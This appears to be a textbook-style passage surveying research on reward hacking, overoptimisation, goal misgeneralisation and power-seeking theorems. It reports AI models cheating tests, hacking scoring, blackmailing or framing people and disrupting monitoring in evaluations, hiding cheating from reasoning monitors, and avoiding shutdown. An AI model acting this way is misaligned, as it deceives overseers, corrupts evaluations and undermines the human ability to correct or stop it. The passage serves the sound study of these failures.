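Designers might hope to find a reward that is simpler than what they want but never leads the agent astray. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. They call the simpler reward a *proxy*. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected return of policy π under the proxy, and J_true(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

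J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

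That changes if the robot can clean a room on some days and not others. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, earns 0.6 a day under both reward functions. Cleaning the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day earns only 0.5 a day under the proxy but 1.5 under the owner's reward function.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in any finite MDP where the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

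The reason is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Policies are therefore like points on a map whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward function is like a tilted plane above the map. If two planes tilt in different directions, some small change in policy always raises the return under one reward function and lowers it under the other. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because there is still room for such a change. A finite set of policies leaves gaps between the points, and Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists.

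This definition is very strict, as they acknowledge, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if no learner would ever find the harmful policy. A proxy can also count as hackable because of a policy that scores badly on it but does a lot of good, such as one where a dishwashing agent solves climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less strict definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. This is closer to what designers worry about, but checking it requires knowing the true reward and which policy is best for the proxy.

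### Boats, boxes and traffic

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players are supposed to finish a course quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

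The CoastRunners agent exploited the scoring rules, but agents can also exploit the physics of a simulated world. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI saw this in 2019 when they trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite.

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. After hundreds of millions of games, the seekers also learned to stand on a box, hold on to it and ride it to the shelter. The designers hadn't realised this was possible. It worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found a different flaw that let them force ramps out of the playing area.

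In 2022, Alexander Pan and colleagues gave agents flawed rewards on purpose. Skalse and colleagues report that this led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In one of them, an agent controlled some of the cars where a side road joined a motorway. The intended goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. A smaller neural network let cars on the side road merge, while a larger one learned to stop them from joining. Blocking cars can raise the reward. For example, nine cars travelling at 30 metres per second and one that never moves have an average speed of 27, which is higher than if all ten travelled at 20.

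In some of these experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A long period in which both improve is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to train further or to use a more capable agent.

### Optimising a learned reward too far

A reward model learned from people's comparisons is also a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao and colleagues measured what happens when training optimises too hard against one. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's judgements, optimised a language model against the second one, and checked the results with the gold model.

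They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning approximately follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. The score rises at first and reaches its peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. The reward model that the language model is trained on would show a higher score throughout. Only the gold model reveals the decline, and designers who rely on people's judgements have no gold model.

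Larger language models started from a higher score and gained less from this training, but they over-optimised by about the same amount. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on people's comparisons. A correction to stop models from winning comparisons by writing longer answers did not eliminate over-optimisation.

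Reward can rise while accuracy falls even when tests or exact answers replace the reward model, if the reward has other components. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which this went on for 1,302 steps.

### Language models that pass tests by cheating

In 2025, Baker and colleagues reported that one of OpenAI's reasoning models, while training on programming tasks, had learned to end programs before the tests could run or to make the tests skip themselves. That June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to hack the scoring in about 30% of runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. In the research tasks, the model could see how its work would be scored, which may explain part of the difference.

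To measure reward hacking, researchers need to distinguish it from success. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) runs every program through two graders, a leaky one that supplies the reward and a strict one that doesn't affect it. If 80% of programs pass the leaky grader and 50% pass both, the other 30% earned their reward through a loophole in the leaky one. Another method is to change the tests so that they contradict the task and a program can pass only by hacking.

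*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) used problems made impossible by contradictory tests to measure what the open model gpt-oss-20b had learned from training on exploitable programming tasks. The model hacked 3% of one set of these problems before the training and 38% afterwards, although it hadn't trained on them. The rate rose only slightly on another set, in which the model had to fix bugs in whole software projects. The rate on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

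### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In the Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, a model that exploited loopholes also began sabotaging code. Outsiders could not inspect the model or its training environments. Two groups have since tried to reproduce the effect with open models.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. They then tested it in situations unrelated to programming. In one, the model could blackmail somebody to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, it managed investments and could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, which would lead the company to give the AI a larger role. Misbehaviour in these situations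 increased at the same point in training as cheating did, and did not increase in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

Jose and Stastny think that text the model read before reinforcement learning explains this. If a model has read that AI systems which cheat are also dangerous in other ways, learning to cheat may make it behave like such a system. To test this, they wrote about 19,000 documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences. A model that read these documents and then learned to cheat justified its ethical choices by their consequences much more often. Neither reading the documents nor learning to cheat had this effect on its own.

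Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a less consistent pattern at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four open models with between 7 and 120 billion parameters. When the prompts described the loopholes but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most runs. When the models had learned about the loopholes only from documents, two of them hacked. Four runs of those two models had the following rates of misbehaviour:

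| Model and run | Framed the colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the first run, the colleague test accounts for more than four-fifths of the average rate of misbehaviour. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more misaligned when trained without loopholes, so hacking may not explain all of its misbehaviour. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with prompts about the loopholes, the largest model learned to hack, but its average rate of misbehaviour fell. In these experiments, models learned to hack much more reliably than they began to misbehave in other ways.

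### When safety training protects a model

Language models usually go through safety training before they are trained on a flawed reward. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested whether this protects them. The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users rewarded good advice, and the other half also tended to reward harmful advice when it was what they wanted to hear. The researchers compared how harmfully each model treated the two groups.

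| Task | Harmful way to please a user | Sign that a user is vulnerable | Correlation between model size and exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging a problem such as drug use | A description in the prompt | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a harmful new habit | A style that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Agreeing with the user's ideology | A style that suggests fixed views | +0.72 |

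Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as therapists, but more in the other two tasks. Eshuijs and colleagues then changed the advice task step by step. Telling the models they were therapists was enough to remove the clear link between size and exploitation. The results came close to the therapy task's only after the prompts also described the users as vulnerable and the users' writing style no longer identified them. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting subtle signs that someone wants approval.

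Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of that size exploited them little or not at all. Size alone therefore doesn't explain why the safety-trained models did better. On-policy training can reinforce only what a model produces, and safety training can make harmful answers very rare. This protection depends on the model recognising that the situation calls for caution. The users were simulated, and the largest model was small by current standards, so the direction of these effects could differ in practice.

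### Would a planner do the same?

A planner with the wrong reward function exploits it too. DeepMind (2020) points out that rewarding the boat in CoastRunners for hitting targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles. A planner with a perfect model of the game would have gone straight to the lagoon and circled there. The fault is a misspecified reward, and the remedy is the same for a planner and a learner. Designers could reward the boat for its change in position along the course, so that moving 10 metres forward earns 10 points, moving 10 metres back loses 10 points, and a full circle earns nothing.

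Planning can make a misspecified reward more harmful, because an exact planner finds the best exploit in its model, however unlikely anyone would be to find it by chance. A learner has to try an exploit before it can learn to use it, and four of the nine flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did not lead to hacking.

A planner can exploit only what its model contains. If the designers of the hide-and-seek game had written down the rules as they understood them, a planner using those rules would not have ridden a box. The seekers learned from the simulator itself, including its bugs. A planner that searched by running the same simulator could also have found the bug, so the danger comes from letting an agent optimise against a system that nobody fully understands. Learning makes this much easier because nobody has to describe the system first. For example, a programming agent's environment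 may be an entire computer, including a project's history and tests.

Designers can also read a plan before anyone acts on it, but a learner has no strategy to read until training produces one, and its early behaviour may give no warning. In the therapy task, three of the models that Eshuijs and colleagues trained treated the two groups of users equally at the start. By the end, one of them was exploiting vulnerable users more than smaller models that had started out worse.

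Correcting the reward also affects planners and trained agents differently. If the workshop adds a penalty for breaking the machine and computes a new plan, the old strategy is gone. A trained agent keeps its habit until further training removes it, and may take the habit into new tasks, as gpt-oss-20b did with problems it had never seen. Cheating can also spread to other misbehaviour in a trained agent, such as framing colleagues. This doesn't happen in a planner with a fixed reward function, because exploiting a flaw in one task gives it no reason to misbehave in other ways.

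### How well the remedies work

Closing loopholes works when designers know about them. Jose and Stastny trained models on their programming tasks with all the known exploits removed, and these models had lower misalignment scores than the ones that learned to hack. But the hide-and-seek designers couldn't have removed a bug they didn't know about. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that fixing individual bugs isn't enough for language models, because these models can reason about how people evaluate them.

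Developers often add a penalty for training a model too far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty raised the score from the learned reward model at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score. Golechha and colleagues tried three penalty settings, including no penalty, and their models learned to hack in most cases. With a higher penalty, one model more often cheated without mentioning it in its written reasoning, which would make the cheating harder to notice.

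Supervisors can also monitor that reasoning. According to Khursheed and colleagues' summary of 2025 work by Baker's group, this catches far more hacking than monitoring actions alone. But if training penalises the model for what the monitor finds, the model learns to hide its intentions. Monitoring is therefore more useful for discovering hacking than as part of the reward.

Teaching a model good values in advance has had limited success. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The model still learned to hack programming tasks, and also rewarding it for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking. The earlier training had some lasting effect, because the model cheated less than the original model on short writing tasks unlike the ones it had trained on. However, monitors caught a smaller share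 of its hacks on programming tasks.

In a parallel experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The models with a constitution took longer to learn this but eventually answered almost as often. In 92% of their harmful answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The researchers suggest that this kind of training may have contributed to recent incidents in which agents broke rules they knew about.

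One remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is allowed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, and Jose and Stastny confirmed it in their own setting. They added a sentence to the training prompts saying that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The added sentence changed what the models learned about themselves from being rewarded for hacking.

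Golechha and colleagues didn't find this benefit. In their experiments, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the highest average rate of misbehaviour. In a discussion of the results, they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to draw conclusions.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, so that developers wouldn't have to change the prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But once it had learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. The model's stated views were therefore a poor guide to how further training would change it.

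Giving the model permission to cheat in the prompt limits how far the misbehaviour spreads, but the model still cheats, so developers have to fix the tests as well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until particular triggers appear in the context, so a model may pass ordinary safety tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

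## Predicting what a trained agent will do

If a model can pass its safety tests and still misbehave later, people need to predict what it will do in untested situations. They can calculate what a policy will do in a known MDP.

### Checking a policy against a known model

In *probabilistic model checking*, engineers write down a property, such as "the chance of ever reaching a forbidden state is below 0.001", and a program uses the transition probabilities to check whether a policy satisfies it.

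Suppose the workshop has one job to finish, and its machine can be Cool, Hot or Broken. Running a cool machine fast finishes the job with probability 0.9 and overheats the machine with probability 0.1. The agent can rest a hot machine, which cools it with probability 0.995 and breaks it with probability 0.005. Or it can keep running the hot machine, which finishes the job with probability 0.95 and breaks the machine with probability 0.05.

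Take the policy that runs a cool machine fast and always rests a hot one. Let x be the chance that the machine breaks before the job is done, starting from Cool, and y the same chance starting from Hot. Then

x = 0.1y and y = 0.005 + 0.995x,

which gives x ≈ 0.00056, so the policy passes. A policy that keeps running a hot machine has x = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it fails.

Every policy in this example has at most a 0.005 chance of breaking the machine. If that maximum had been below 0.001, the engineers could have let an agent learn by trial and error without checking what it learned. The calculation doesn't use the reward function, so it holds even for an agent with the wrong goal. But it depends on the transition probabilities. If resting breaks a hot machine 1% of the time instead of 0.5%, x rises to 0.0011 and the first policy fails too.

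A program can check a trained neural network in the same way if it can list every state and look up what the network does there. It can't do this for backgammon, which has 10²⁰ states, and nobody has the transition probabilities for an office computer. Developers therefore rely on tests. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 0.001, they need about 3,000 test runs with no failures, and the result applies only to situations drawn from the same mix as the tests.

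### Runs that differ only in their random seed

Knowing the MDP and the learning algorithm is often not enough to predict a trained policy. The greedy agent in the workshop keeps whichever action it tries first, so a coin toss at the start can permanently determine whether it chooses careful or fast use. A larger program makes millions of random choices, including the network's starting weights and the actions it explores, all determined by a single number called the *random seed*.

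In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged runner ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the groups looked like two different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and some splits will differ widely by chance, so the result mainly shows that five runs are too few. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer.

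Network size and implementation also affected scores. With PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, a simulated hopping robot scored 2,790 on average when the policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Three published implementations of another algorithm, TRPO, scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task with networks of the same size.

Researchers now have much larger samples. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. In one task, swinging a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO runs failed. Researchers usually report an average and a standard error, which can hide these failures. If 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0, the average is 560, which is not close to any run's score. The standard error is only about 37, and it shrinks as researchers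 add runs, because it measures uncertainty about the average rather than how much the runs differ.

Tanaka and Mahmood instead measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. On 21 tasks that all four algorithms they compared could learn to some extent, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC, another common method. TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four, averaged 12%. In their supervised learning experiments, where a network learns from correct answers, the gap never exceeded 5%.

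The variation between runs comes from the seed. In *GzDRL* (2026), five runs of a hovering task in a robot simulator had identical learning curves when they used the same seed, while the curves of five runs with different seeds varied widely. Repeating a run exactly can therefore reproduce its policy, but it doesn't help predict the policy before the first run.

Language models' scores seem to vary less between runs, probably because all the runs start from the same pretrained model. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on programming with reinforcement learning, and its scores had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point across three seeds. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1 point. *SD-Search* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.8 points over five seeds for a small model that learned to use a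 search engine.

Pretraining also uses random seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that larger models' predictions grew more alike again across seeds late in pretraining, while smaller models' never did.

Other behaviour can still vary widely between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned three times to reason in Greek. All three versions reasoned entirely in Greek, but the share of questions they never answered in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), language models learned to play games where players can cooperate or defect. In one game, two runs ended with the reward of a player who always defects, while the others learned to earn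 more. The paper traces the poor runs to a technical fault, a growing mismatch between the probabilities the program used to generate text and those it used in training.

The starting model also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints, or saved stages, of the same language model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and the results differed. A complete record of the training answers and rewards is therefore not enough to predict the outcome.

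### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Training directly shapes an agent's behaviour only in the states it visits during training. Its behaviour in other states depends on how its neural network generalises.

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The game generates levels at random, so the agent can't memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

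This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly on it when the coin moved. A planner with the game's rules and the same reward function would have gone to the coin wherever it was, so this danger comes from learning.

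Langosco and colleagues also define the failure formally. They compare how probable an agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed policy with no goal. In a small grid, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 99.99% for one that went to the goal's old position and 7% for one that got stuck. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a probability for each, so it quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

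Even after the CoinRun agent failed, the researchers could not tell exactly what it had learned. It might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the program that estimates values, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. Whether the coin was visible made no measurable difference to its estimates. Someone predicting the agent's behaviour from these estimates would have expected it to stop at the wall.

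In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although preferring colour or shape would have earned the same reward during training.

The learned goal can also be a means to the intended one. In a maze with keys and chests, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

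More varied training can prevent the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the CoinRun training levels greatly reduced the failures. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the goal was always somewhere in the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. Designers also have to know which feature to vary, and in these experiments they knew because they had created the ambiguity.

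*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few unusual levels might not be enough. If the coin is away from the end in only one level in 1,000, an agent that always runs right loses at most 0.1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes training the agent to minimise its largest expected regret, which gives extra weight to the levels where it does worst. In theory, with idealised training, this prevents the failure, but current methods only make it less common. They also can't help if the designers' program never generates a level that separates the two goals.

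*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem as a lemma. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, the training process may produce an agent that pursues either one elsewhere. A capable agent must learn how its environment works, but many goals may be compatible with that knowledge.

The evidence for language models is less direct. An early example, from 2022, involved prompting rather than reinforcement learning. DeepMind researchers gave the Gopher model example dialogues in which it asked for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum. When the sum had no unknown variables, the model still asked a needless question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in grids that contained an object that resembled a goal but had no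 use in the task. The agent reliably solved tasks that required a key, but the useless objects also influenced its behaviour. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. The researchers didn't control the model's training data, so the experiment can't establish that the model learned the wrong goal in training.

### What theorems about optimal policies imply

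If nobody can tell which goal an agent has learned, it would help to know what agents with many different goals have in common. Alex Turner and colleagues studied this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which they published in its final form in 2021. They define the *power* of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an agent could do from there:

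POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)].

V*_R(s) is the best possible value of s under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the factor in front puts the result on the scale of a single reward.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off forever or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, any one of which it can stay in forever. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average value of the largest of three such numbers.

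The theorem is about which action is optimal. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms and to being off in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the rooms. In those cases, an agent that gives enough weight to distant rewards will enter the corridor. So for three quarters of these reward functions, the optimal policy avoids being switched off, although none of them includes a reward for survival itself.

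The theorem extends this to any finite MDP with a suitable symmetry. Roughly, the options after one action must include a copy of the options after the other. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and its results about where an agent ends up in the long run require a discount factor close to 1. It holds for most ways of assigning the rewards, so it can't be used to predict what is optimal for a particular reward function. In the workshop at p = 0.10, for example, the optimal policy breaks the machine, which removes every option the agent has. The paper also describes a small MDP where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first isn't more likely to be optimal.

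Real agents are seldom optimal. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results about power to policies whose value is within some margin ε of the best. This helps only if we know the agent is within that margin. The CoinRun agent was close to optimal in training but far from it once the coin moved.

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality. They considered any decision-making procedure that people can *retarget*, meaning redirect to other outcomes by changing some parameter, such as where the reward is. Suppose a training process produces an agent that switches itself off when the highest reward is for being off. If swapping that reward with the reward for any of the three rooms makes the process produce an agent that goes to that room instead, then each parameter setting that leads to being off has three counterparts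 that lead to a room. The same counting argument then applies, even if the agent makes mistakes or settles for outcomes that are good enough. But developers don't choose parameters at random, and the theorem doesn't show which settings they will use.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to cover trained agents more directly in 2023. They assume that training gives the agent a goal drawn at random from all those compatible with the rewards it received. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can accept or avoid being shut down. If it never saw that situation's three rooms or the off state in training, its training rewards don't limit how it values them. All 24 ways of ranking the four states are then equally likely, and the agent avoids being off in three quarters of cases. Under these assumptions, goal misgeneralisation makes shutdown avoidance likely.

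The main objection is that training doesn't select at random among the goals compatible with it. In the maze with the gem, preferring colour and preferring shape were both compatible with training, but the agent preferred colour 89% of the time. Networks learn some features more easily than others, which could make avoiding shutdown either more or less likely than the count implies. For a language model, text about AI systems and shutdown also affects this likelihood. A defender could reply that counting is a reasonable starting point for anyone who doesn't know which features a network learns more easily, but the result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Treating the three rooms as a single outcome lowers the calculated chance of avoiding shutdown from three quarters to one half.

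A second objection applies even if goals are random. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that random desires do make some choices more likely, including ones that leave more options open, but not by enough to support strong claims about catastrophe. Keeping options open is also very different from taking control of a country. Turner himself has warned against applying the theorems, which are about optimal policies, to trained agents. This fits his argument that training doesn't generally produce agents that seek reward.

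The theorems show that an agent, whether a planner or a learner, can avoid being switched off without any special desire to survive. For a planner, people can compute from its actual reward function whether it will do so. They can't do this for a trained agent because they lack the necessary information about its goal, and the theorems don't supply it.

### Forecasting the score

Developers can predict how well a language model will score much better than they can predict its goals. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, where a GPU-hour is one hour's use of one of the processors on which developers train these models. They found that the share of problems a model solves after an amount of computing C approximately follows

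R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling it approaches, and C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain. B determines how steeply the score rises.

In the main test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training on mathematics closely predicted its scores up to 100,000 GPU-hours. For a larger model, the curve was fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and used to predict scores up to 45,000.

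This is impressive, but late predictions can be easier than they look. Suppose a model starts at 30% and has a ceiling of 61%, with B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours. The formula gives 58.2% at 50,000 GPU-hours and 59.5% at 100,000. Someone who predicted no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would be wrong by only 1.3 points at 100,000. Forecasts from early in training are more useful because they let developers compare methods before paying for a long run.

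*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by the same amount each time computing doubles. Both accounted for over 99% of the variation in the existing data on average (R² above 0.99). Predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the computing used for the fit, but less consistent for programming and planning.

A good fit to the data doesn't show which curve will predict better beyond it. In the example above, if each doubling after 50,000 GPU-hours adds 1.3 points, the simpler curve gives 66% at 64 times as much computing, while the S-shaped one gives 61%. The simpler curve would eventually pass 100%, so it can only be an approximation over a limited range.

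Each curve also applies to only one training method. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods they tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier results would not predict. They measured scores on 1,000 problems held out from the training collection, so the curves predict performance on similar problems.

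Small benchmarks add more uncertainty. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed used to sample their answers. On small benchmarks like AIME 2024, the standard deviation of a model's score could be as high as 15 points.

Developers could forecast a model's score perfectly and still not know how the model will earn it. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that runs right can get exactly the same score. A programming model can pass its tests by writing good code or by hacking the tests, and its score is the same either way. In a less dramatic example from *Correctness vs Efficiency*, two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, trained with different selections of tests, scored 61.7% and 61.6%, but the first exceeded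 time or memory limits more often when it failed.

### Forecasting behaviour from the training history

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what training has made it value. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to infer this from the order of an agent's training. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. Some agents had one target and others had two in succession. The researchers then had the agents choose between pairs of objects, including many objects they had never seen.

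The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right about 90% of the time for pairs they had left out when calculating the scores. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents were still drawn to features of the first target after training on the second.

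Brown and Young predict these choices by giving every feature a value and adding up the values of an object's features. Training on a target raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4, all values start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn.

| Value after training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First target: red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
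| Second target: red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The second stage needs to add only 2 points, because the agent already values red. Half of that goes to red and half to the ring shape. Given a choice between a cross and a ring of some new colour, the agent now prefers the cross, although its latest training was on rings. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are e to the power of the difference in value, so a difference of 1 point means the agent chooses the cross about 2.7 times as often as the ring.

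The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature to affect the value of another. After Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two, but a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. Brown and Young also trained each agent with just one seed, in one kind of maze and with one type of network, so it isn't clear how well the method would work elsewhere.

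Language models go through several stages of training, and developers need to know whether the effects of safety training last through the later ones. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 144 simulated office and household tasks. Many tasks were legitimate requests with missing information. In one, a user asked the agent to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't give the new dose. Before safety training, one model guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose.

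Plaut then trained the models to be more helpful. He calculated how much of the improvement in safety remained as

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

Safety scores of 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, in the order they first appear in the formula, would give 0.84. The average in the experiment was also 0.84, meaning that 84% of the improvement remained. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

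This is encouraging, but it may not apply to reinforcement learning. Plaut used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse examples, so the model couldn't discover new behaviour by trying it. He also can't rule out that his helpfulness training was weak. Earlier studies, mostly of chat models asked to do something harmful, found that even a small amount of further training could undo safety training. Khursheed and colleagues trained models on a written constitution, and those models later learned to hack programming tasks.

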